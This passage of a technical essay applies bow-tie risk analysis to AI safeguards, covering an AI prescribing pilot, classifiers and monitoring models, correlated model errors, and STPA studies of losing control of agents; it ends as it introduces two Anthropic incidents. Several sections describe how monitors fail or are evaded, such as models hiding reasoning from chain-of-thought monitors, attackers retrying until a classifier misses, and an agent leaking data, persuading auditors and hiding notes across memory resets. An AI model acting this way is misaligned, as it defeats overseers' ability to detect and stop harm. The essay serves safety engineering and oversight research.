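The upper limits in the table use the zero-failure formula from the taxiing example. They assume that the AI does not change and that the physician notices every error. If the physician noticed only 80% of errors, a clean record would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.7% after 100 patients and 0.75% after 500. Even an error rate at the 3% limit would mean about 12 unsuitable prescriptions among the next 400 patients, whose prescriptions no physician checks before they are issued.

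These limits apply to all prescriptions combined. If the list contained five medicines and physicians had checked 20 prescriptions for each, finding no errors for one medicine would still be consistent with an error rate of nearly 14% for that medicine. Another Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, avoids this problem. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe in that class alone. If those reviews find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2% for each class.

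### From barriers to indicators

The table below lists an indicator for each barrier. The success rates in the claims, the thresholds, and the responses are all illustrative.

| Barrier | Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Demand count | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of treatments (documented) | The system cannot issue a prescription for a medicine off the list | Off-list prescriptions issued | Any | Off-list prescriptions that the AI attempts | Stop prescribing until engineers repair the block |
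| Safety questions that block certain medicines (supposed) | A patient who reports a pregnancy or allergy cannot receive a medicine it rules out | Such medicines issued | Any | Patients who report a pregnancy or a relevant allergy | Withdraw the medicine from the list and contact the patients |
| The AI's assessment (documented, but its use as a barrier is supposed) | The AI turns away at least 90% of patients who need different care | Unsuitable patients whom the AI accepts | More than 5 in 30 | Patients whom a physician judges unsuitable, including those the AI turned away | A physician approves every prescription again |
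| Physician approval, patients 1 to 100 (documented) | The physician rejects at least 95% of unsuitable proposals | Fictitious unsuitable cases that the physician approves | More than 4 in 40 | Fictitious cases mixed in with real ones | A second physician checks every proposal |
| Physician review, patients 101 to 500 (documented) | The physician finds an unsuitable prescription and contacts the patient within two days | Unsuitable prescriptions missed or handled late | Any | Unsuitable prescriptions issued, as a second reviewer establishes | Return to approval before issue |

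The first two barriers are engineered, so a single failure refutes the claim. One missed or late case also refutes the claim about physician review, because that claim allows no exceptions. The AI's assessment and physician approval will sometimes fail even when they work as well as the safety case assumes, so their thresholds have to allow for chance. An AI that wrongly accepts 10% of unsuitable patients has about a 7% chance of breaching its threshold in 30 demands, and one that accepts 30% has about a 92% chance. The threshold for physician approval has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and about a 92% chance of detecting a physician who misses one unsuitable case in five.

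The AI's assessment faces a demand only when someone asks for treatment but needs something else. If that is true of 5% of patients, the first 100 would include about five demands, and the first 500 about 25. After five demands with no failures, the assessment could still be letting through as many as 45% of unsuitable patients. After 25 with no failures, the limit would be about 11%. The operator would need about 600 patients to collect the 30 demands in the table, and both periods of full review would be over by then. It could get an answer sooner by giving the AI test cases with known answers before launch, as offshore operators test valves without waiting for a fire.

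Physician approval has even fewer natural demands, because a physician can correct the AI only when the AI is wrong. A good AI might make no unsuitable proposals in its first 100, so a physician who approved them all without looking would have a perfect record. The fictitious cases are meant to reveal whether a physician is approving proposals without checking them.

The indicators also need a definition of an error. Two competent physicians may choose different creams for the same patient, so a physician's disagreement with the AI doesn't always show that the prescription was unsuitable. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the renewal pilot's analysis compares incidents with supervising clinicians' decisions and grades the incidents by risk to the patient, using a published framework. Reported incidents have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An acne pilot could use the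 same kind of grading, with a threshold of zero for serious errors and a higher threshold for minor errors.

### The effect of a breach at each stage

Suppose that 5% of patients are unsuitable, the AI wrongly accepts 10% of those, and a physician misses 5% of the AI's errors. Per 100,000 patients, the system would issue 25 unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage. In the second, it would issue 500, and physicians would later find all but 25. If physicians then sampled only one prescription in 20, the system would still issue 500, but about 476 would go uncorrected. On these assumptions, moving from full review to sampling makes uncorrected errors 19 times as common, even though the remaining barriers work as well as before.

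Now suppose the AI's assessment gets worse and it accepts 9 of 30 unsuitable patients. The indicator breaches its threshold, and the claim that the AI turns away at least 90% of such patients becomes doubtful. If the true failure rate has tripled to 30%, the risk ratio is 3 at every stage, but the increase adds about 50 uncorrected unsuitable prescriptions per 100,000 patients in the first two stages and about 950 in the third. The same reading therefore warrants a faster response later in the pilot, when physicians review fewer prescriptions.

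These calculations assume that the AI and the physician fail independently, which is doubtful for some threats. If a patient does not mention a pregnancy, both may approve an unsuitable medicine because they rely on the patient's answers. A pharmacist with access to the patient's other prescriptions might notice, and would be a more independent barrier than a second physician who read the same form.

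### What a weekly sample can detect

After the 500th patient, the weekly sample becomes the main source of physician-checked data on the AI, and it yields much less than full review. If the system issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks ten at random, collecting another 500 checked prescriptions would take 50 weeks, almost the length of the pilot. One week's sample with no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

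A sudden deterioration could therefore go undetected for weeks. If the share of unsuitable prescriptions rose from 0.5% to 5%, the physician would have to check 59 prescriptions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At ten checks a week, this would take about six weeks, during which the system would issue about 60 unsuitable prescriptions.

Dinsmore reports that the renewal pilot samples approximately 10% of prescriptions once its AI works alone. A percentage has an advantage over a fixed number if the service grows. With 2,000 acne prescriptions a week, a physician who still checked ten a week would again need about six weeks to complete 59 checks, and the system would issue about 600 unsuitable prescriptions in that time. A 10% sample would reach 59 checks within the first week, after about 30 unsuitable prescriptions. But it would require 200 checks a week, so the review workload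 would grow with the service.

The sample can also supply an indicator for the top event. If the claim is that no more than 1% of prescriptions are unsuitable, the operator could set a threshold of more than two errors in the last 100 sampled prescriptions. The chance of breaching that threshold is about 8% if the true rate is 1%, which would be a false alarm, and about 88% if the true rate is 5%. These figures hold only if the sample is random. Choosing the cases that look most doubtful would find more errors per check, but it would not show how common errors are.

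Updating the AI would make the shortage of data worse. The evidence from the first 500 patients is about the version that treated them, and a new version introduced in the third stage would start with only ten checked prescriptions a week. The operator could instead once again require prescriptions to be approved before issue for the new version's first 100 patients, which would take less than four days at 200 prescriptions a week.

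## Can a learned component serve as a barrier?

The bow tie for the acne pilot treats an AI's assessment of the patient as a barrier. This barrier is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training a model, whereas engineers specify how a valve or a fixed list of medicines behaves. AI developers use several other learned barriers. A trained refusal is a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A content classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A monitoring model reviews an AI agent's actions and flags those that look dangerous.

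The process-safety rules require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, and an active barrier must detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A single model does all three when it refuses a request, and so does a classifier that blocks what it detects. A monitoring model that only writes alerts to a log is just the detecting part of a barrier, because something else has to stop the agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes a more complete arrangement, in which monitors block an agent's actions before the actions cause harm.

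Occasional misses do not disqualify a classifier as a barrier, just as occasional failures do not disqualify a riser valve. But a learned barrier's misses can cluster. A classifier that misses 2% of harmful requests overall might catch almost all of those that resemble its training data and miss a fifth of the rest, a difference that a single failure probability does not show.

### Barrier integrity that depends on conditions

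Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, built a bow tie for autonomous vehicles in which each barrier's chance of success changes with the state of the system. The state consists of any faults currently present, the environment, and the outputs of monitors that check the system as it runs. If event *e₁* leads to event *e₂* unless one of several barriers stops it, then:

*R(e₂ | s) = R(e₁ | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × P(barrier 2 fails | s), and so on*

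*R* is how often an event occurs, and *s* is the current state. The software applies this formula to each threat line, adds the results to get the rate of the top event, and applies the formula again between the top event and each consequence.

The main example is a simulated car in a city. The threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. A neural network that drives from camera images is the preventive barrier against both. The top event is that the car approaches an obstacle at an unsafe speed, and the recovery barrier is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar. Braking is less likely to succeed in heavier rain, and it cannot succeed if the radar fails.

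The neural network's chance of success depends on seven readings. Six are yes-or-no readings that show whether each of three cameras is blurred or blocked. Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations in which the car met another vehicle. For each reading, they estimated the chance of failure as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2), which is the beta-binomial update starting from Beta(1, 1). Six yes-or-no readings have 64 combinations, so 300 simulations would provide an average of fewer than five examples of each. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each reading separately and combined the results, which assumes that the readings are independent.

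The seventh reading comes from a detector of unfamiliar inputs. This is a second neural network, which learned to compress and reconstruct 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes. It reconstructs unusual images badly, and a series of large errors raises its score. Hartsell and colleagues linked the score to the driving network's chance of success with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The general form of a falling sigmoid is:

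*P(success | m) = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (m − m₀)))*

Here *m* is the detector's score, *m₀* is the score at which success and failure are equally likely, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. For example, if *m₀* were 5 and *k* were 1, the chance of success would be about 95% at a score of 2 and about 5% at a score of 8.

In about 600 further simulations, the car crashed more often when the estimated collision rate was higher. Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimates with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average across all the simulations. The changing estimates fitted the results better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better), even though the fixed rate was calculated from those same results. The method overestimated risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors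 that supplied its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to about 0.22 seconds.

The simulated car crashed almost every minute, which provided plenty of data. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that failures in a finished product would be much rarer and that random simulations might not include them. The simulations also used bright images, blur and blocked cameras, which the detectors were built to recognise, so the results do not show how well the method handles a change its designers did not expect.

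A second trial used a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline and avoided obstacles. When one thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. Hartsell and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they had not yet checked the estimates against many runs.

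They left it to future work to update the probabilities from operating data and to give the risk estimate a margin of error. Denney and Pai's aircraft example later updated the probabilities, but only for one set of conditions at a time and without the margin of error. Herd and Heinemann's method tracks uncertainty during operation, but for claims in a safety case, not for the risk on a bow tie. An operator who wanted all of these features would have to combine the methods.

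### When a measured failure rate stops applying

The same approach would suit a chatbot's content classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests that resemble its training data and 20% of unfamiliar ones that do not. If 5% of harmful requests are unfamiliar, it misses about 2% overall. If the service opens in a new market and the unfamiliar share rises to 20%, it misses 4.8%. The overall miss rate more than doubles, although the classifier and both of its conditional failure rates are unchanged.

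An update to the classifier is an obvious reason to measure it again, but a monitor can also weaken when the developer updates the model it watches. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before answering. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two properties that could defeat such a monitor: the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and its ability to control what it writes. The monitor can't detect a harmful plan if the model writes nothing about it.

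OpenAI found that models become better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. A monitor's test results with an old agent may therefore be weak evidence of the monitor's integrity with a new one.

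Attackers pose a different problem because, unlike rising petrol, they search for failures and can keep trying until they find one. If a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests at random, someone who makes 100 separate attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat or share the successful request, so the classifier might miss almost all later requests of that kind until the developer repairs it. This might not show up at all in the average miss rate over all traffic.

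Developers rarely have real attacks to test a monitor on before deployment, so they use fabricated records of an agent causing harm. According to UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. This difference is much larger than sampling error. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and counted 20 misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 0.12% to 0.31%. That interval would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and the monitor could miss other attacks a hundred times as often.

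### Faults and attacks on one bow tie

A bow tie can show attacks as well as accidents. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (Arnaboldi and Aspinall, 2022) combines safety engineers' fault trees with security engineers' attack trees, which show the steps an attacker could take. It represents a barrier against a fault and a defence against an attack as the same kind of gate.

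Arnaboldi and Aspinall use the example of 4 October 2021, when all Facebook's services failed for about six hours. An engineer sent out a faulty update that an automatic checker should have caught. A safety procedure then took the company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, off the internet. They put this sequence on the left of the bow-tie diagram, beside a hypothetical attack that leads to the same top event.

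The right side of the diagram shows why the failure lasted so long. Engineers could have repaired the servers remotely, but a security response had disabled remote access, so they had to reach the machines in person. Arnaboldi and Aspinall call such measures antagonistic, because the right response to an attack can prevent engineers from responding properly to a fault. An AI operator could face the same conflict. If a monitor detects a possible attack and cuts off an agent's access to a database, this stops further damage but also prevents the agent from undoing changes it has already made.

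Arnaboldi and Aspinall use only the diagram's logic, without calculating probabilities. To add probabilities, an operator should put ordinary and deliberate demands on separate lines, because the same barrier can have a different integrity on each. Suppose a classifier misses 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests and 23% of those from determined attackers. If attackers make 1% of 10,000 harmful requests, about 43 get through, 23 of them from attackers. If attackers make 5%, about 134 get through. An operator who monitored only the overall miss rate would see it triple and might look for a defect in the classifier, when the cause was a larger share of requests from attackers.

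### Barriers that fail together

Whether a trained refusal is an independent barrier depends on the threat. When a user asks for dangerous information, the refusal stands between the request and the harm. But if the threat is that the model pursues its own aims, the refusal cannot count as an independent barrier, because it depends on the model that poses the threat.

A monitoring model may have a lot in common with the agent it watches, even though the two run separately. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If similar training left the agent and the monitor with the same blind spot, both could treat a dangerous action as safe.

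The failure of several barriers for one shared reason is a common-cause failure. Two barriers that each fail in 10% of demands fail together in only 1% if their failures are independent. Now suppose a fifth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause that disables both. The shared cause accounts for 2% of demands, and separate failures account for the other 8% of each barrier's demands:

*Both fail ≈ 0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264, or about 2.6%*

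Adding more barriers with the same weakness hardly helps, as the table shows.

| Barriers, each failing in 10% of demands | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With four barriers, a safety case that assumed independence would understate the chance of total failure by a factor of about 200.

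Unfamiliar inputs can be a common cause of failure. Suppose two barriers each miss 1% of familiar harmful requests and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and 5% of harmful requests are unfamiliar. Each barrier misses about 2% overall, and multiplying these averages gives an estimate that both miss about 0.04%. Multiplying the rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar requests, then taking the weighted average, gives 0.21%, more than five times as high.

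The same consideration applies to ReSonAte. While the car is driving, the software knows the current conditions and multiplies the probabilities for those conditions. For unknown conditions, Hartsell and colleagues give a formula that averages the probabilities for the preventive barriers and the recovery barriers separately. If heavy rain weakened both the driving network and the emergency braking, the formula would understate the risk.

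### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models often make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

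These percentages leave out how often both models were wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to what a monitor does. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured joint failures directly. They studied 15 models with publicly available weights and counted how often two of them accepted the same false claim. If the models' error rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

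*Joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both are wrong at once 2.8% of the time (1% + 1.8%). This is close to the 2.6% in the common-cause example, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a monitor from a different model family did very little to prevent shared errors. They used simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. The correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring the particular pair is much more informative than knowing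 who made each model.

When Gorbett and colleagues switched from the models' written verdicts to the internal classifiers, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy rather than diversity, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before. On average, a second reader disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate reader's mistakes. All of these tests used fixed claims that were true or false, which is a different task from monitoring an agent through a long task. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

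With three or more barriers, even the correlation between each pair does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three barriers each fail 10 of 100 tests, and each pair fails together on one test. The pairwise correlations are the same whether that is one test shared by all three pairs or a different test for each pair, but the chance that a harmful request passes all three barriers is 1% in the first case and zero in the second.

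In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. Because mathematics problems are not harmful requests, the result doesn't estimate how often safeguards fail, but it is a good reason to test all the barriers on a line together.

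Methods for making models safe may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. One method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and a third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three are cheap and fit how developers already build models. All three could fail if, for example, models learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if checking an answer were nearly as hard as producing it. Dung and Mai found that training on people's ratings could fail under five of the seven conditions, and the other two methods under the same five and one more.

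Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement about which conditions apply, not on measured failures. It also covers training methods, which are not barriers under the process-safety rules. If a developer uses all three methods to train one model to refuse harmful requests, the bow tie should show one barrier, the refusal. Counting each method separately would be like counting a supervisor and the supervisor's training as two barriers.

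### Can anyone check a learned barrier?

An inspector can watch a riser valve close and time it, but an auditor has to judge a classifier mainly by its behaviour in tests, because nobody can look at its internal numbers and list every request it will block. A safety case can still set a performance standard for the classifier. It could claim, for example, that the classifier blocks at least 99% of a specified set of harmful requests, and an outside tester could check the claim.

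Monitoring models also depend on what they can observe. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors need to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies. UK AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their effectiveness is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

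Reading a model's chain of thought is one of those techniques. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a metric and a set of tests for monitorability, and finds that frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Reading the chain of thought worked better than looking at actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), co-written by researchers from several leading AI companies, warns that this advantage may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The warning matters because OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. The two properties OpenAI measured could serve as leading indicators for a monitor that reads reasoning, since they can get worse before the monitor misses anything.

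monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about the monitors there, much as independent inspectors do on British offshore installations. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and a third is that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The claim about coverage deserves its own indicator, such as the share of agent sessions that a monitor reviews. A monitor can have an excellent miss rate in tests and still offer no protection in a session it never sees.

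### Indicators for learned barriers

Supporters of learned barriers can reply that developers can test a classifier more thoroughly than anyone tests a valve. The average Norwegian facility tested its riser valves 19 times in 2025. If none had failed, the record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. For a classifier that made no errors in 100,000 tests, the upper limit would be 0.003%. Developers can also repeat the tests at any time without shutting anything down.

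This is an advantage, but a large number of tests makes an estimate precise only for demands like those in the tests. Closing a valve in a test is similar to closing it in an emergency, but a fabricated attack may differ greatly from a real one, as the range from 0.2% to 23% shows. A learned barrier can therefore have a place on a bow tie if the operator states which kinds of demand and which model versions its integrity applies to. The operator should not multiply its failure rate by another barrier's until someone has measured how often the two fail together.

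Four indicators would monitor these conditions. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Indicator | Claim | Threshold | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on seeded tests, which are cases with known answers | The classifier misses at most 1% of each known kind of harmful request | More than 15 misses in 1,000 cases of any kind | Kinds of request that nobody has listed |
| Input shift | At most 5% of requests are unlike those in the tests | More than 6% of a day's 10,000 requests | Changes that the detector does not recognise |
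| Joint failure rate | The classifier and the monitor both miss at most 1% of harmful cases | More than 15 joint failures in 1,000 cases | Shared causes that are absent from the test cases |
| Use of untested versions | The test results apply to the models in use | Any request handled by an untested combination | Changes that nobody records |

The threshold for seeded tests has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the miss rate is exactly 1%, and about an 84% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. With ten kinds of request, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is about 40%, so the operator should repeat a failed test with new cases before concluding that the classifier has weakened. Attack cases need a separate result for each method of generating them. The safety case should rely on the worst credible result, because an average would depend on the mix of methods the testers chose.

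When unfamiliar inputs rise, the operator is relying less on tested conditions, but the barrier has not necessarily weakened. The size of the effect depends on how the barrier performs on unfamiliar inputs, which ReSonAte's sigmoid describes for the car. The operator therefore has to label a sample of these inputs and test the barrier on them. The detector also needs checking. Gorbett and colleagues trained a model to find claims that two other models had wrongly accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar ones.

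To measure joint failures, the operator has to run every seeded case through both barriers, even if the classifier blocks it. Otherwise the monitor never receives the cases that the classifier blocks, and the operator can't tell whether the two fail independently. If each barrier fails 10% of the time, the operator should expect about 10 joint failures in 1,000 cases if the barriers fail independently, and about 26 in the common-cause example. The threshold of 15 joint failures would detect the common cause about 99% of the time. With only 100 cases, the expected numbers would be 1 and 2.6, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

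Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that does not need known answers. They show two models a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false statement. An operator could ask two monitors whether an action is within an agent's permissions and, separately, whether it is outside them. The number of shared contradictions is a minimum for the number of joint failures. It can be far below the true number, because two monitors that consistently give the same wrong answer never contradict themselves.

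The operator should retest after a change to the barrier or the model it protects against, and the version record should include settings as well as software. Changing the score at which a classifier blocks a request can change its integrity without retraining. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims at their original settings. The figure fell to 13.3% when the researchers made the models stricter about what they accepted as true.

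## What can a bow tie do about hazards nobody has listed?

Running a classifier and a monitor on the same test cases shows how often both miss a harmful request, but an agent may also cause harm by a route that goes through neither. A bow tie has no line for a route nobody has thought of, so it has no barrier, claim or indicator for that route either.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the lines on a bow tie account for two losses per 100,000 operations, and a route that nobody drew causes three more. The calculated risk is then less than half the true risk, even if every indicator is on target. If the risk from the drawn lines doubled, the bow tie would also give the wrong risk ratio. It would give 2, but the true risk would have risen from five losses to seven, a ratio of 1.4.

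Critics have two further objections. A bow tie needs a definite top event, so it cannot represent harm that builds up without one. It also attributes accidents to failed barriers, but some accidents happen while every part works as designed.

### An explosion without a failed barrier

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the protective devices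 all worked as designed.

Everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. People who held that belief would not have drawn a line for a runaway reaction on a bow tie. Routine tests of the outlet and the relief devices could have given good results until the day of the explosion.

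A bow tie could still show this accident. The reaction would be a threat, and the closing of the outlet would be a degradation factor for pressure relief. Relief devices too small for the reaction would also break the rule that a barrier must be effective. But the plant's staff lacked the knowledge to draw this line on the diagram, and the bow-tie method would not have supplied it.

### Three other methods, applied to a coding agent

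In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for ways an AI company could lose control of an agent that writes its code. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They decided against bow ties because, they argued, bow ties miss hazards that come from interactions between parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They did not test these arguments by drawing a bow tie and comparing its results with their own.

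The researchers used public documents to describe a generic AI developer, which they assumed already had monitoring, human code review and restricted permissions. They then applied three methods.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for gaps in who controls what. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to a plan they compiled from developers' published safety frameworks and from laws. The documents named no person or team for four tasks: looking after the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents. They named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could scale it back. Companies may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so publicly.

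System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram who gives commands to whom and what information comes back, then ask how each command could become unsafe. One hazard found this way was that the safety team might shut down an agent too late, because the decision procedure is slow or a warning is waiting in a queue. The public documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, even if the monitor and the shutdown command both worked.

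The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create danger. It produced four patterns. The last column of the table shows where each could go on a bow tie, which Carlucci and colleagues did not consider.

| Pattern | How it weakens safety | Place on a bow tie |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Staff grant exceptions, remove alert rules that have caught nothing, and keep the same review rules as the workload grows | A degradation factor that several barriers share |
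| Model swap | A new model arrives overnight, but the monitors still suit the old one | A degradation factor with a known starting date |
| Anchored review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code and look for what it describes | A degradation factor for human review |
| Codebase saturation | The agent's code and tests become the standard for judging its later work | No clear place, because it changes how people measure the barriers |

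Most of what the three methods found would fit on a bow tie once somebody knew about it, the exception being codebase saturation. A late shutdown breaches a time limit, much like a riser valve that takes longer than 30 seconds to close. If a task has no owner, Lewis and Smith's question about who maintains each barrier goes unanswered.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs. They had only public descriptions of how people are supposed to work, whereas FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls, so it is unsuitable for an agent that deliberately deceives its monitors.

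### An STPA of an AI safety case

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses STPA to check a published safety case sketch. The sketch concerns an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might try to leak confidential code. The safeguards include monitoring models, a human auditor, and software that erases the agent's memory between tasks.

The analysis had four stages. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, and concentrated on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. The second stage was a diagram of who controls what. Mylius then asked of each command what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it wrongly, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted for the wrong length of time. In the last stage, Mylius chose four of the unsafe commands and worked out how each might come about:

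- The safety team sees the agent sending out data but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished.
- A bug stops the memory reset from working, and nothing checks that the memory has gone.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that malicious work is harmless.
- The agent hides notes in files it is allowed to edit, so it can continue a plan after each reset.

Some of these lead directly to indicators. For the memory reset, an operator could count how often a test still finds information from the previous task after a reset.

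Mylius concludes that STPA revealed causes that the sketch had not made explicit. This is modest evidence, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The hazards came from a threat model that Mylius assumed already existed, so STPA found new causes of listed hazards, which is easier than finding unlisted hazards. All six losses were also the company's own, although Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's.

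Leveson describes a stronger test, which Jamal and colleagues carried out at a fertiliser plant in 2022. Before the plant opened, an expert team had done a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which works through possible deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and time. However, the test covered only one plant, and it compared STPA with HAZOP, not with a bow tie.

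The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) claims more broadly that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause they found and many more. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA and has an interest in its success, but she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have weaknesses.

### Where does the system end?

STPA may face some of the same difficulties as the bow tie when the AI is very capable. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works, because trying to do so immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. According to Long, these are the questions of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

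Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They usually put the parts the designer controls inside it and treat everything else as the environment. Long explains that if the boundary is too small, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things that nobody at the company can control. Engineers then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering intended use rather than attacks.

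These decisions are fairly easy for a petrol tank, or for an AI that can only prescribe from a short list of acne treatments. An agent with a web browser can reach so many systems that its environment has no obvious boundary. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), which takes its title from a book by Leveson, adds that AI can act on the people and institutions that are supposed to control it, for example by influencing politicians, sabotaging safety research or manipulating its users. An STPA diagram that shows only regulators controlling companies and companies controlling agents would then lack the arrows from agents back up to companies and regulators.

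### Two incidents at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed two cases that harmed or could have harmed outsiders. Both are useful for testing what a bow tie could have included beforehand.

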